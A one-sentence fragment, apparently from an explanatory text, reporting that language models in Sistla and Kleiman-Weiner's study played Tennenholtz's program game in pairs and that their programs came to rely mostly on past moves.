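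Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's language models played Tennenholtz's game itself, but only in pairs, and their programs soon relied mostly on past moves.
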